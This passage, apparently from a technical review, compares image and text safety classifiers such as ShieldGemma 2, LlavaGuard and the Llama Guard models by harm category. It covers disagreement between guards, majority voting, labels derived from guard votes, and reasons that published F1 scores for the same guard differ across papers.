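| Health | 4 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| Self-harm | 4 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
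| Harassment | 5 | 0.43 | 0.68 |
| Spam | 3 | 0.36 | 0.54 |
| Hate | 5 | 0.35 | 0.53 |

Qu and colleagues identify hate, harassment and self-harm as the weak categories, but spam is also weak. Each average covers a different group of classifiers, which could distort the order. The pattern still holds for the three vision-language models alone, which have scores in every row and average 0.80 for sexual content and 0.30 for hate.

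A classifier can catch most hateful images and still have a low F1 for hate. GPT-4V missed 14% of hateful images but flagged 43% of the safe images in that category. Q16 missed 31% of the hateful images and flagged 17% of the safe ones. Much of the reduction in GPT-4V's score came from false alarms, and the small share of hateful images in the test lowered it further. Both models also classified some well-known symbols as safe, including a tattooed swastika and the antisemitic "Happy Merchant" meme.

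Researchers often fill gaps in coverage by running Q16 and NudeNet together and treating an image as unsafe if either one flags it. The pair covers 10 of the 11 categories and has an overall F1 of 0.665, not far below GPT-4V's 0.709, which also includes spam.

These scores, like the other UnsafeBench results, come from older classifiers and don't predict how a newer guard will perform on hate or self-harm content.

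### ShieldGemma 2's three policies

Google built ShieldGemma 2 for images alone and gave it only three policies. Google used two of them, on dangerous content and violence, to relabel UnsafeBench. The third prohibits images of explicit or graphic sexual acts.

On Google's internal test, the guard's F1 was 88.6% for sexual content, 93.7% for danger and 85.0% for violence. On the UnsafeBench images that Google relabelled, its F1 for sexual content fell to 64.2%. GPT-4o mini's F1 fell by a similar amount, from 80.3% to 57.1%, so the second test was probably harder or contained a smaller share of sexual images. The guard flagged 11% of the safe images under the danger policy and 4% under the violence policy.

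The three default policies do not cover hate, harassment or misinformation. Operators can give the guard their own policies, but *ShieldGemma 2* notes that the developers tuned the model only for the default three. Adding a hate policy therefore expands the guard's stated categories but doesn't show that it can detect hate.

Even within the guard's three categories, Google's team excludes from its scope harm that arises only from combining a harmless picture with the words printed on it, such as an ordinary photo of a bridge with a caption encouraging suicide. Memes often work this way, so an evaluator should give images with printed text their own column in the grid, because high recall on ordinary photographs doesn't show how well the guard handles them.

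The documentation for the three guards supports the following summary. The numbers are categories in the default policy.

| Guard | Text alone | Image alone | Image with text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | Outside intended use | Outside intended use | 13 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 14 | Not addressed in the card | 13 |
| ShieldGemma 2 | Not accepted | 3 | Conversations out of scope |

### Category results for moderation tools in 2026

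Few newer results are reported by category, and FalconEye's errors on discriminatory depictions suggest that hate remains a weak point. *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models* (Giakoumoglou, Schinas and Papadopoulos, 2026) provides a broader test of tools that companies already use. It covers OpenAI's moderation service, Amazon's image-analysis service Rekognition, and Google's ShieldGemma, all tested on 1,500 AI-generated images. The ShieldGemma model was presumably the second version, since the original accepts only text.

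Eight annotators rated the images, with at least four votes on each. The researchers counted even mild harm as unsafe, which makes high recall harder to reach. The first figure in each cell is recall at a threshold of 0.5. The second is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that a random unsafe image gets a higher score than a random safe one, so guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

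| Harm shown | OpenAI | Rekognition | ShieldGemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violence | 69%, 0.94 | 63%, 0.81 | 37%, 0.79 |
| Sexual content | 30%, 0.92 | 71%, 0.83 | 20%, 0.50 |
| Self-harm | 15%, 0.95 | 65%, 0.71 | 59%, 0.68 |
| Hate | 4%, 0.49 | 7%, 0.53 | 56%, 0.64 |
| Stereotypes | 8%, 0.47 | 0%, 0.49 | 32%, 0.46 |

OpenAI's service has low recall on both self-harm and hate, but for different reasons. It ranks self-harm images very well, with an AUC of 0.95, so a lower threshold would catch many more of them. Its AUC for hate is only 0.49, so changing the threshold would not help. Giakoumoglou and colleagues report that neither OpenAI's service nor ShieldGemma has a specific category for hate or stereotypes, so for these two harms they used each tool's highest score in any category. OpenAI's service does have usable scores for sexual, violent and self-harm images.

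The missing category is a simpler explanation for OpenAI's result on hate than its training data. Giakoumoglou and colleagues suggest that the tools struggle because their developers trained them mainly on real photographs. That cannot be the main reason here, since OpenAI's service ranks violent, sexual and self-harm images very well, and those are AI-generated too.

Rekognition was right every time it flagged hate, but it caught only about 17 of roughly 244 hateful images. A detector that recognises a few specific symbols would produce this pattern. ShieldGemma caught 56% of the hateful images, but only 22% of its flags were correct, in a set where about 16% of all images were hateful. Its higher recall is therefore due in large part to flagging more images of every kind.

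ShieldGemma's AUC on sexual content was no better than chance, which is hard to believe because sexual content is one of its three policies. The researchers may have used a different version or an unsuitable prompt, or the guard may really fail on these images. Until someone checks the cause, its other scores in this test may also be unreliable.

### Flagging an item and naming its category

A guard can correctly flag an image as unsafe but assign it the wrong harm category. If it flags 90 of 100 unsafe images and names the correct category for 70 of them, its recall is 90%, but it gets both the flag and the category right for only 70% of the images. The flag is enough for an operator who blocks everything unsafe, but an operator who shows a helpline number for self-harm, or permits sexual content but prohibits sex crimes, also needs the correct category.

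OpenAI's service illustrates the difference. Giakoumoglou and colleagues ran it on the labelled sample and on a larger set of images from five generators. In the larger set, it flagged between 46% and 73% of the images made from self-harm prompts as violent, depending on the generator, but only 0.5% to 13% as self-harm. People who rated a sample of such images found violence in 72% and self-harm in about 35%, so many of the violence flags were probably correct. An operator who blocks both categories would probably stop far more of the self-harm images than the 15% recall suggests.

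Wang and colleagues scored category naming separately from the safe or unsafe verdict. On the 3,900 items in SafeAtlas-Bench that have a harm category, their 8B guard chose the correct category out of 15 for 76.7%, compared with 73.3% for GPT-5.4. Of these items, 1,000 belong to the level "safe leaning disputed", which two-way scoring counts as safe, so a guard could name all of their categories correctly and still be wrong to flag them.

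The guard did best on risky financial practices (88%), defamation (85%) and toxic content (84%), and worst on false beliefs (53%), trade and compliance (62%) and influence operations (65%). Its lead over GPT-5.4 is too large to be due to chance, but it had trained on categories assigned by the same process, which gave it an advantage.

Some of the errors come from overlapping categories in the taxonomy. The guard labelled 25 items of fraud or deceptive action as violations of personal property. In SafeAtlas-VL, academic dishonesty belongs to the fraud category and plagiarism to the property category. A picture of a plagiarised essay fits both, so a reasonable answer can count as an error.

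Chi and colleagues published F1 scores for Llama Guard 3 Vision in 13 harm categories, but they do not state whether the guard had to name the right category or only flag the content. The category scores average 0.876, while the overall F1 on responses is 0.938. The gap could arise because the category scores require the right category as well as a flag, or because the larger categories are easier. The scoring rule also affects what the F1 of 0.698 for child exploitation means. If the score requires the right category, the guard may catch most of this material but classify some of it as sex crimes. If a flag is enough, the low score must come from missed material, false alarms or both.

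## How often guards disagree with one another

Two guards can have the same F1 and still flag different items. Suppose guards A and B classify 1,000 items, 100 of them unsafe. Each catches 70 unsafe items and flags 30 safe ones, so both have a precision, recall and F1 of 0.70. Their verdicts could still line up like this:

| | B flags | B does not flag |
|---|---|---|
| **A flags** | 55 | 45 |
| **A does not flag** | 45 | 855 |

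If 50 of the 55 items that both guards flag are unsafe, each guard catches 20 unsafe items that the other misses. Replacing guard A with guard B would leave the F1 score unchanged but reverse 90 verdicts.

The guards agree on 91% of items, but most of that agreement comes from the 855 items that neither flags. Of the 145 items that at least one guard flags, they agree on only 38%. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is 0.50.

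In *Dual-Adversarial Safety Alignment* (2026), Llama Guard and a judge based on a DeepSeek model labelled the same 400 text responses. Both flagged 36, Llama Guard alone flagged 26, the DeepSeek-based judge alone flagged 13, and neither flagged 325. Raw agreement was 90%, and the counts give a kappa of 0.59. The two judges give similar estimates of how often the tested model answers unsafely (15.5% and 12.3%). But they are not interchangeable as filters, because the DeepSeek-based judge passed 26 of the 62 responses that Llama Guard flagged.

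### Three guards on the same requests and responses

The three guards that Wang and colleagues used to label SafeAtlas-VL, Qwen3Guard (8B), GuardReasoner-VL (7B) and Llama Guard 4 (12B), often gave different verdicts on the same item. For one pair, a minimum rate of disagreement can be calculated from their scores on SafeAtlas-Bench, which has 2,000 requests, 1,200 of which count as unsafe. GuardReasoner-VL-7B has an F1 of 86.1% on the benchmark and Llama Guard 4 has 61.1%. Whatever their false positives, two guards with these scores must have disagreed on at least 379 requests, or 19%. The true figure is probably higher, since the minimum assumes that nearly all their disagreements run in one direction.

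On responses, the same two guards have F1 scores of 73.5% and 74.3%. These scores don't give a useful minimum for how often the guards disagree, because two guards with nearly equal F1 may flag almost the same responses or very different ones.

None of these rates would apply to ordinary traffic, because the benchmark has equal numbers of requests at each of its five safety levels, and three of those levels consist of requests on which the guards disagreed.

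Some of the disagreement arises because Qwen3Guard reads only text, while the other two guards also receive the image. If a user sends a photo of someone else's front door and asks "What's the quickest way through this?", the text doesn't show what "this" refers to, and neither a more capable text model nor a different policy would supply that information.

### From 12 combinations to five levels

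This table lists the 12 combinations of verdicts that map to the five safety levels. Each row of the middle column covers two combinations, because either multimodal guard could be the one that flags the item.

| Qwen3Guard | Both multimodal guards: safe | One safe, one unsafe | Both multimodal guards: unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe core | Middle levels | Middle levels |
| Controversial | Middle levels | Middle levels | Middle levels |
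| Unsafe | Middle levels | Middle levels | Unsafe core |

Wang and colleagues sorted the ten disputed combinations into the three middle levels by how often existing data labelled the items in each combination unsafe. For example, if Qwen3Guard passed 300 items that both other guards flagged, and 240 of those were labelled unsafe, the combination would have an unsafe rate of 80% and would probably belong in "unsafe leaning disputed". A majority vote would give those 300 items the same label as items that all three guards flagged.

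The rise in unsafe rates across the middle levels is largely a result of how Wang and colleagues grouped the combinations, because they calculated the rates on the same data they had used for the grouping. This weakens their claim that the steady rise from one level to the next supports the order of the levels. The rates at the two ends are better evidence, because the only criterion for placing items there was that all three guards agreed. In those cases, the existing label nearly always matched their verdict.

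### Different ability or different standards

Wang and colleagues offer two explanations for the disagreement. The guards may differ in ability, so that one recognises a forged passport in a picture and another misses it. They may also apply different standards, so that both recognise a gambling advert but only one treats it as harmful.

*RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, September 2026), a text-only study, shows how much standards can matter. It tested five language models that answer questions using retrieved documents, giving each model 346 harmful questions under each of four document conditions. Three text guards (Llama Guard 3, the original ShieldGemma and WildGuard) classified the 6,920 answers. The table shows the share that each guard flagged.

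| Subject of the question | Llama Guard 3 | ShieldGemma | WildGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud and scams | 14.8% | 0.2% | 16.2% |
| Financial crimes | 17.2% | 0.8% | 23.0% |
| Cyberattacks | 24.0% | 4.2% | 22.2% |
| Assault | 8.2% | 26.0% | 23.0% |
| Chemical weapons | 15.8% | 33.0% | 19.0% |
| **All 20 subjects** | **14.1%** | **16.9%** | **19.6%** |

ShieldGemma and Llama Guard flagged answers at similar overall rates, but ShieldGemma flagged almost no answers about fraud, and it flagged twice as many about chemical weapons as Llama Guard did. ShieldGemma's four policies cover dangerous content, harassment, hate speech and sexually explicit content. None of them names fraud, so its near-zero rate there seems to reflect a difference in standards. That explanation fits Llama Guard's low rate on assault less well, because Llama Guard's taxonomy includes violent crimes.

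Llama Guard and WildGuard had a kappa of 0.66, while the two pairs that include ShieldGemma had kappas of 0.47 and 0.48. Together with the overall flag rates, these values imply raw agreement of about 84% to 90%, which on its own would have made all three guards look nearly interchangeable. They may be interchangeable for comparing language models, since Indira Saravanan and Fraser found that the guards generally showed the same trends across models and conditions, even where the absolute rates differed.

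Disagreement is rarely so frequent that random error can't explain it. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026) compared automated judges with expert-audited labels on Chinese answers. One judge, PolyGuard, conflicted with the labels on 94.6% of ordinary items about violence and terrorism. A judge that could not tell safe from unsafe answers would usually do better, so the cause must be systematic, such as a very different rule or a mistake in how the researchers read PolyGuard's output.

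An evaluator could separate differences in standards from differences in ability by giving every guard the same written policy and running the items again. Any disagreement that disappears came from standards, and the rest would come mostly from ability. Some guards follow a new policy poorly, however, which would also look like low ability. Wang and colleagues did not run this test, so the share of disagreement due to each cause in SafeAtlas-VL is unknown.

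### Copying each guard's verdicts

Wang and colleagues did test whether the verdicts of each guard follow a pattern. They froze their trained SafeAtlas model and added three small classifiers to its internal features, one for each guard. Each classifier learned to predict what its guard would answer. These are the results for the 8B model:

| Guard | Verdicts predicted correctly | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
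| Qwen3Guard (three labels) | 86.8% | 0.773 |
| GuardReasoner-VL | 80.8% | 0.617 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 90.2% | 0.753 |

Llama Guard 4 has the highest raw agreement but not the highest kappa, because its verdicts are split unevenly, which makes them easier to match by chance. If each classifier flagged items about as often as the guard it copied, the kappas imply that GuardReasoner-VL flagged about half of the items and Llama Guard 4 about 27%, so the two guards disagreed on at least 23%.

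The results show that the guards' verdicts on disputed cases are systematic, because no classifier could predict random verdicts better than chance. But systematic verdicts can still be wrong. A guard that flagged every request mentioning a foreign country would be very easy to copy, though most of its flags would be mistakes. How accurately a classifier copies each guard therefore doesn't show which guard is right, or even which is better.

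This also doesn't show whether the guards disagree because they differ in ability or in standards. A guard that always fails to read small print in pictures is as predictable as one with a rule that permits gambling. Before freezing the model, Wang and colleagues had trained it to write out all three guards' verdicts, so the classifiers used features already shaped for the task. A copy built on an ordinary vision-language model might have been less accurate.

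GuardReasoner-VL was the hardest guard to copy at all three model sizes, possibly because its decision rule is more complicated. Chance variation in its written reasoning probably explains little of the difficulty, since repeated runs of its 3B version on the same text rarely changed the verdict.

### Guards as labellers of a test set

The request and response labels in SafeAtlas-Bench come from the same three guards, and two of them also appear in the benchmark's results table. To see why this matters, suppose three guards are each right on 80% of items, their errors are independent, and their majority vote becomes the label.

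| Guard being scored | True accuracy | Accuracy against the vote |
|---|---|---|
| One of the three labellers | 80% | 84.0% |
| An outside guard | 80% | 73.8% |
| A perfect guard | 100% | 89.6% |
| A copy of the vote | 89.6% | 100% |

A guard that voted on the labels scores ten points higher than an equally good guard that did not, because its own vote helped decide them. Even a guard that is always correct scores lower than one that copies the outcome of the vote.

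SafeAtlas Guard is the closest to such a copy, since Wang and colleagues trained it on labels from the same process. Its 8B version scores 95.4% on SafeAtlas-Bench's requests and 93.2% on its responses, beating the best rivals by 9.3 and 7.4 points. On the outside tests of multimodal requests and responses, it ranges from 4.3 points ahead of the best rival to 12 points behind. Wang and colleagues exclude SafeAtlas-Bench from their averages, so this advantage does not affect their headline comparison.

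He and colleagues provide an outside check with their own test set, JudiBench, whose labels started as human annotations. The first two score columns give F1 on unsafe items. The JudiBench columns cover items with a single image and average the F1 for content to block and the F1 for content to allow, so only the order of the scores and the gaps between them can be compared across the two sets of columns.

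| Guard | SafeAtlas-Bench requests | SafeAtlas-Bench responses | JudiBench requests | JudiBench responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeAtlas Guard 8B | 95.4 | 93.2 | 80.3 | 74.9 |
| GuardReasoner-VL-7B | 86.1 | 73.5 | 79.9 | 78.7 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 61.1 | 74.3 | 78.0 | 79.5 |

On JudiBench, SafeAtlas Guard's lead over Llama Guard 4 on requests shrinks from 34 points to two, and on responses it falls behind both rivals. JudiBench follows a different policy, which may suit some guards better than others. Even so, SafeAtlas Guard's earlier lead of about 19 points on responses seems unlikely to have come mainly from better recognition of harm, since it became a deficit on JudiBench.

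Llama Guard 4 scored only 61.1% on requests, even though its own verdicts helped determine the labels. Wang and colleagues count the middle level as unsafe, and Llama Guard 4 often rated requests safe when the other guards did not. Its score therefore mostly measures how much it disagrees with the group's combined verdict. Llama Guard 4 may be missing harm, or the other two guards may be flagging too much.

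Researchers can investigate this further because Wang and colleagues provide, to those who ask for access, all three guards' verdicts with each request and response. Rebuilding the labels from the other two guards alone would be a fair way to score Llama Guard 4, because it removes that model's own vote, although the labels would still reflect the guards' verdicts. Human labels on a few hundred disputed items would be more informative.

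### What a vote gains and what it keeps

Combining guards helps when their errors are independent. If three such guards each miss 20% of unsafe items and flag 10% of safe ones, a majority vote misses 10.4% and flags 2.8%, so both error rates fall. Flagging an item whenever any guard flags it would cut misses to 0.8% but raise false positives to 27.1%.

The gain shrinks when the guards miss the same items. In the next table, each guard still misses 20% of unsafe items, but they all miss some of the same ones.

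| Misses common to all guards | Vote of three misses | Vote of seven misses |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.4% | 3.3% |
| Half | 13.1% | 10.4% |
| All | 20.0% | 20.0% |

Adding guards to the vote removes independent errors but not shared ones. If half the misses were shared, the vote's miss rate could not fall below 10%, however many guards were added.

Guards are likely to share errors when they are trained on the same datasets or on one another's labels, or when they start from the same base model. Adding SafeAtlas Guard to a vote with Qwen3Guard, GuardReasoner-VL and Llama Guard 4 would add much less information than adding an independent guard, because SafeAtlas Guard learned from the other three. *Do Encoders Suffice?* (2026) used a majority vote of seven text judges to average out their individual biases, but two of the seven were successive versions of Llama Guard, so any bias they shared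 would count twice.

*Who Judges the Judges?* reports a case in which seven automated judges all missed most of the unsafe answers. The answers were in Chinese and came from requests to write acrostics. Each judge caught between 0.7% and 13.8% of the unsafe ones. A majority vote requires four judges to agree, so it could have caught at most 24% of them, however the judges' correct flags overlapped.

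Voting can also be stricter about some harms than others without anyone having chosen that policy. Indira Saravanan and Fraser called an answer unsafe when at least two of their three guards flagged it. ShieldGemma flagged almost nothing about fraud, so an answer about fraud usually needed flags from both of the other guards, while flags from any two were enough for an answer about chemical weapons.

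Agreement within a group is poor evidence that its labels are correct. The seven judges in *Do Encoders Suffice?* had a Fleiss' kappa of 0.23 on the full dataset and 0.81 on a subset selected for high confidence. If confidence meant that most judges agreed, selecting for it would have raised kappa whether or not the labels were right.

Disagreement is more useful for deciding which items people should check. A team with a limited budget could send the disputed items to human annotators and accept most unanimous verdicts. It should still have people check a random sample of the unanimous ones, because disagreement can't reveal an error that all the guards share.

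## Why published scores for the same guard differ

Two papers can report F1 scores for the same guard that differ by one point or by 40. The papers may use different labels, items, policy text, prompts, thresholds or releases of the guard, and chance adds some variation. A few guards appear in enough papers to show which of these differences mattered.

### Reruns on the same test sets

The simplest comparison is a rerun, in which a second team tests the same guard on the same items. Liu and colleagues published scores for Llama Guard 3 Vision and for their own GuardReasoner-VL-3B. Wang and colleagues later ran both guards on several of the same sets. The scores are F1 in percent.

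| Guard | Test set | First published | Rerun | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | HarmBench responses | 80.9 | 79.3 | −1.6 |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | SafeRLHF responses | 41.7 | 43.7 | +2.0 |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | SPA-VL-Eval requests | 54.9 | 52.5 | −2.4 |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | SPA-VL-Eval responses | 41.4 | 40.3 | −1.1 |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | HarmImageTest | 0.5 | 0.0 | −0.5 |
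| GuardReasoner-VL-3B | HarmBench responses | 85.8 | 86.0 | +0.2 |
| GuardReasoner-VL-3B | SafeRLHF responses | 66.4 | 66.6 | +0.2 |
| GuardReasoner-VL-3B | SPA-VL-Eval requests | 86.5 | 83.9 | −2.6 |
| GuardReasoner-VL-3B | SPA-VL-Eval responses | 71.2 | 73.2 | +2.0 |
| GuardReasoner-VL-3B | HarmImageTest | 70.9 | 64.4 | −6.5 |

Excluding the last row, the scores differ by 1.4 points on average and by 2.6 at most. For SafeRLHF and SPA-VL-Eval, Wang and colleagues used the splits and preprocessing that Liu and colleagues had released, which probably reduced the differences. Given differences of this size, a lead of one or two points in a table that mixes scores from different papers is weak evidence that one guard is better.

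*When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* gives the same figures as the "first published" column. Na ran his own guards but apparently took the other scores from the official release, so these figures are not a third measurement.

The 6.5-point drop on HarmImageTest needs another explanation. Random variation in the guard's written reasoning is probably too small to account for it. When Na had the guard generate its reasoning again, 7.8% of its verdicts on images changed, which would be 78 verdicts on 1,000 images. If each change were as likely to fix an error as to cause one, the number of correct verdicts would typically shift by about nine, which would move F1 by one or two points.

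The two teams may have used slightly different images. Wang and colleagues describe their copy of HarmImageTest as a public aggregate, which may lack some of the original images. Different prompts or generation settings could also have lowered the score. The papers don't give enough detail to choose between these explanations.

The difference is large enough to change a ranking. With a score of 70.9%, GuardReasoner-VL-3B would have ranked first on HarmImageTest among the guards that Wang and colleagues tested, instead of behind LlavaGuard and SafeAtlas Guard. The 8B SafeAtlas Guard's average lead over GuardReasoner-VL-3B would have shrunk from 4.1 points to 3.2.

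### Agreement on VLGuard and a 40-point gap on BeaverTails-V

Scores on VLGuard are also close. *LLaVAShield* (2025) reports an F1 of 64.8% for Llama Guard 4, and Wang and colleagues measured 63.9%. For LLaVAShield itself, the figures are 90.5% and 88.2%, respectively.

The rates in *LLaVAShield* correspond to whole numbers of VLGuard's 1,000 unsafe and 558 safe requests, so its team almost certainly used the full test set:

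| Guard | Unsafe requests flagged | Safe requests flagged | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 481 of 1,000 | 2 of 558 | 64.8% |
| LLaVAShield | 987 of 1,000 | 193 of 558 | 90.5% |

LLaVAShield's large lead is repeatable, but its false-positive rate (FPR) is 35%, against 0.4% for Llama Guard 4. Reproducing an F1 score confirms the measurement, but it doesn't mean the guard with the higher score is the better choice.

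Two teams got very different results for Llama Guard 3 Vision on BeaverTails-V. Ji and colleagues, who built the dataset, reported an F1 of 74%, with the guard flagging 84% of the unsafe items and 71% of the safe ones. Wang and colleagues measured an F1 of 37.9% on the requests and 34.4% on the responses. If the requests are all unsafe, an F1 of 37.9% means the guard flagged only 23% of them.

The guard flagged most items in one test and under a quarter of the requests in the other, probably because the teams gave it different inputs or category lists, or interpreted its output differently. The published scores don't show which. Different labels can't explain the gap, because labels don't affect a guard's verdicts. A different mix of responses is also an unlikely explanation. With the error rates that Ji and colleagues reported, an F1 of 34.4% would require only about 19% of the responses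 to be unsafe, while their own F1 implies about 62%.

### LlavaGuard on its own test set

LlavaGuard's F1 on its own test set was 14 points lower when another team ran it. Helff and colleagues report a recall of 91.4% and a precision of 88.0%, which give an F1 of 89.6%. Wang and colleagues measured an F1 of 75.6%.

Part of the drop probably comes from the altered policies in the test data. Helff and colleagues call items policy exceptions when they are safe only because their policy text permits the violated category. Their published scores are consistent with a test set of 360 unsafe and 464 safe items, and 90 of the safe items appear to be exceptions. LlavaGuard classified 80 of those 90 correctly.

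Wang and colleagues list the image as the only input for this test, so they probably used one policy throughout. Without the altered policy, LlavaGuard would be right to flag the exceptions, but each flag would count as a false positive under the labels. If it flagged 91% of the exceptions, as it does with other unsafe images, its false positives would rise from 45 to 117 and its F1 would fall to 81.6%. The missing policy text could therefore explain about eight of the 14 points.

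The other six points could come from a different release of the guard or the dataset. Helff and colleagues describe 5,466 samples, while Wang and colleagues list 4,940. If the altered policies were missing, their absence also lowered the scores of other guards that correctly flagged the exceptions.

The low score for Llama Guard 3 Vision on this set is consistent across papers. Helff and colleagues found that it caught only two of the 360 unsafe images, for an F1 of 1.1%, and Wang and colleagues measured 0.0%.

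### LlavaGuard under two policies

Google tested LlavaGuard twice on the same images, once with LlavaGuard's policy and prompt and once with Google's. The labels followed Google's policy both times. The F1 scores come from *ShieldGemma 2*. The false-positive rates for the internal test are calculated from that test's precision, recall and share of unsafe images.

| Test | F1, own policy | F1, Google's policy | FPR, own policy | FPR, Google's policy |
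|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal, sexual | 63.0% | 80.0% | 66% | 31% |
| Internal, danger | 80.3% | 85.8% | About 100% | 39% |
| Internal, violence | 53.8% | 57.0% | 81% | 71% |
| Relabelled UnsafeBench, sexual | 37.8% | 42.1% | Not published | Not published |
| Relabelled UnsafeBench, danger | Not published | Not published | 73% | 31% |
| Relabelled UnsafeBench, violence | Not published | Not published | 87% | 60% |

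Google's instructions improved every score. On sexual images in the internal test, they cut the FPR by more than half and raised recall from 93.1% to 98.9%. The new instructions made the guard's verdicts fit Google's labels better. Changing the threshold could not have produced both gains, because it would have moved recall and the FPR in the same direction.

Google's team changed the policy and the prompt together, so the test can't show which one made the difference. LlavaGuard's prompt covers nine categories at once, while Google's covers one. If the team counted any "unsafe" verdict as a positive, a picture of a weapon that LlavaGuard flagged under its own policy would have counted as a false positive in the sexual-content test.

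Even with Google's instructions, LlavaGuard flagged 71% of the safe images in the violence test, and GPT-4o mini flagged about 70%. Both models seem to apply Google's violence policy more broadly than it was applied in labelling the test images. ShieldGemma 2 had an advantage because it was trained on examples labelled under this policy, while the other two were given only the policy's text.

These results also limit what can be concluded from LlavaGuard's success on policy exceptions. An instruction that permits a whole category is fairly easy to follow, but a narrower definition of violence requires the guard to work out which content within the category is still prohibited.

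*LLaVAShield* describes a similar test with the same limitation. The researchers took 50 dialogues that both LLaVAShield and GPT-5-mini had classified as unsafe, removed the violated categories from the policy, and ran both models again. LLaVAShield flagged none of the dialogues, while GPT-5-mini flagged 30% on the user's side and 34% on the assistant's. With only 50 dialogues, the 95% interval for LLaVAShield's FPR is 0% to 7%.

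A guard that answered "safe" whenever the policy was shorter would also get a perfect score on that test. LlavaGuard's test data avoid this weakness because some of the altered policies permit only unrelated categories.

### KidsNanny and the reversed ranking

ShieldGemma 2 leads LlavaGuard by at least 22 points on sexual content in Google's relabelled version of UnsafeBench, but LlavaGuard leads in a later test that used the original labels. Panchal, Talsaniya and colleagues (2026) ran that test in *KidsNanny* to compare their company's commercial child-safety filter with both guards. They used 1,054 images from UnsafeBench's sexual category, 683 of them labelled unsafe.

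| Guard | F1, Google's labels | F1, original labels | Recall, original labels | FPR, original labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LlavaGuard | 37.8% or 42.1%, depending on policy | 84.6% | 83% | 25% |
| ShieldGemma 2 | 64.2% | 76.7% | 94% | 93% |
| Flagging everything | Not published | 78.6% | 100% | 100% |

The FPRs are calculated from the published precision and recall.

The change in labels could explain nearly all of the gap between LlavaGuard's published scores. In the KidsNanny test, LlavaGuard flagged 567 unsafe images and 91 safe ones. If annotators relabeled the same images under Google's narrower policy and kept only a third of the unsafe labels, 228 would remain. If LlavaGuard still flagged the same 658 images and caught the same share of the unsafe ones, about 189 of its flags would be correct. Its F1 would fall from 84.6% to 43%, close to Google's figures.

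The one-third figure is an assumption, because Google did not publish how many sexual images it relabelled as safe. The direction is still plausible, because Google's policy prohibits explicit or graphic sexual acts, while LlavaGuard has separate categories for sexual content and nudity. A guard that flags ordinary nudity will score higher under a broad definition than under Google's.

Labels can't explain ShieldGemma 2's results in the same way. It flagged about 984 of the 1,054 images in the KidsNanny test. Only 228 were labelled unsafe, so even if it had caught all of them, its F1 could not have been above 38%, compared with the 64.2% that Google reports. ShieldGemma 2 must have run at a very different operating point in the two tests, or on very different images.

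The FPR of 93% seems more likely to come from a different prompt or a mistake in running the guard than from an ordinary difference in thresholds. Tuning the threshold hardly changed ShieldGemma 2's F1 in Google's internal test, and Panchal and colleagues used default settings and the same kind of two-way threshold for every model.

The KidsNanny figures for ShieldGemma 2 also contradict one another:

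- The precision and recall imply an accuracy of 63.1%, but the published accuracy is 64.8%. That is exactly the accuracy of flagging every image.
- A recall of 93.56% on the full set means that the guard missed 44 unsafe images. On a subset of 257 images that contain text, its published recall is 40%, which means that it missed 93. A guard can't miss more images in a subset than in the whole set.

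The second contradiction suggests that the team ran the guard with different settings for the subset. On the subset, ShieldGemma 2 flagged 62 of 155 unsafe images and 23 of 102 safe ones, a much smaller share than in the full test. Until someone reruns the full test, its 76.7% result is not good evidence for or against the guard.

ShieldGemma also did badly on sexual images in Giakoumoglou and colleagues' test. The guard may therefore be unreliable on images that differ from Google's, unless both teams made a similar mistake when running it.

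Panchal and colleagues noticed that their F1 for ShieldGemma 2 was 12 points higher than Google's. They suggested that a different threshold, prompt or test set might explain the gap, but did not mention that Google had relabelled the images.

The choice of images and the guard's release are also possible causes. Google used only examples from UnsafeBench's test split that fit its policies, while the KidsNanny set is probably the whole sexual category. Panchal and colleagues specify version 1.2 of LlavaGuard, but Google says only that it used the 7B model. Because all these differences occurred together, we can't tell from the two papers how much each contributed.

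Published scores for NudeNet, the older nudity detector, differ widely even with the original labels. Qu and colleagues reported F1 scores of 65.0% on web images and 59.6% on generated ones, so its score on both together must lie between those figures. Panchal and colleagues measured 76.0%, at least 11 points higher, on what should be the same images. NudeNet detects body parts, and an evaluator has to decide which ones make an image unsafe. A difference in that decision, or a newer release of NudeNet, could explain the gap.

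### ShieldGemma 2's categories on another dataset

The developers of SafeLLaVA, an assistant with a built-in image classifier, tried to make guards comparable by mapping their categories to ShieldGemma 2's three. They used 748 images from their own test set, HoliSafe-Bench. These are the F1 scores in percent:

| Category | LlavaGuard | ShieldGemma 2 | Llama Guard 3 Vision | Llama Guard 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
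| Sexual | 79.9 | 76.1 | 82.8 | 22.8 |
| Danger | 72.8 | 48.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Violence | 61.8 | 19.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

LlavaGuard again scores higher than ShieldGemma 2, although by less than four points on sexual content. But for this test the developers kept only images whose original label belonged to one of the three categories, so the set appears to contain no safe images. A false positive here means the guard assigned an unsafe image to the wrong category. The scores therefore don't measure false alarms on safe images, which were LlavaGuard's main weakness in Google's tests.

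The mapping also penalises some correct answers. It places weapon-related violence under "violence" but LlavaGuard's weapons category under "danger", so it counts an error when LlavaGuard correctly assigns a picture of armed violence to its weapons category. The mismatch is reversed for suicide, which the test labels place under "danger" while the mapping places LlavaGuard's self-harm category under "violence".

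Two policies can also use the same category names but define them differently. The labels still followed the definitions in HoliSafe-Bench, whereas Google relabelled its images one by one. Relabelling is slower, but it can catch a picture that counts as violent under one definition and harmless under another. A mapping misses such pictures because it moves the whole category at once.

Llama Guard 3 Vision's 82.8% on sexual images is hard to reconcile with its near-zero scores on other image-only tests. SafeLLaVA's developers gave their own model each image with a request to describe it. If they did the same for Llama Guard 3 Vision, the added text might have helped, but it would not explain the zeros for danger and violence. Llama Guard 4's 12.9% recall on sexual images fits the low recall implied by its other image scores.

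### Developers who test their own guards

Most of these papers come from a team that built one of the guards it compares, and that guard usually ranks first. The team may have chosen the data, written the policy, supplied the labels or tuned the threshold, and any of these can favor its own guard.

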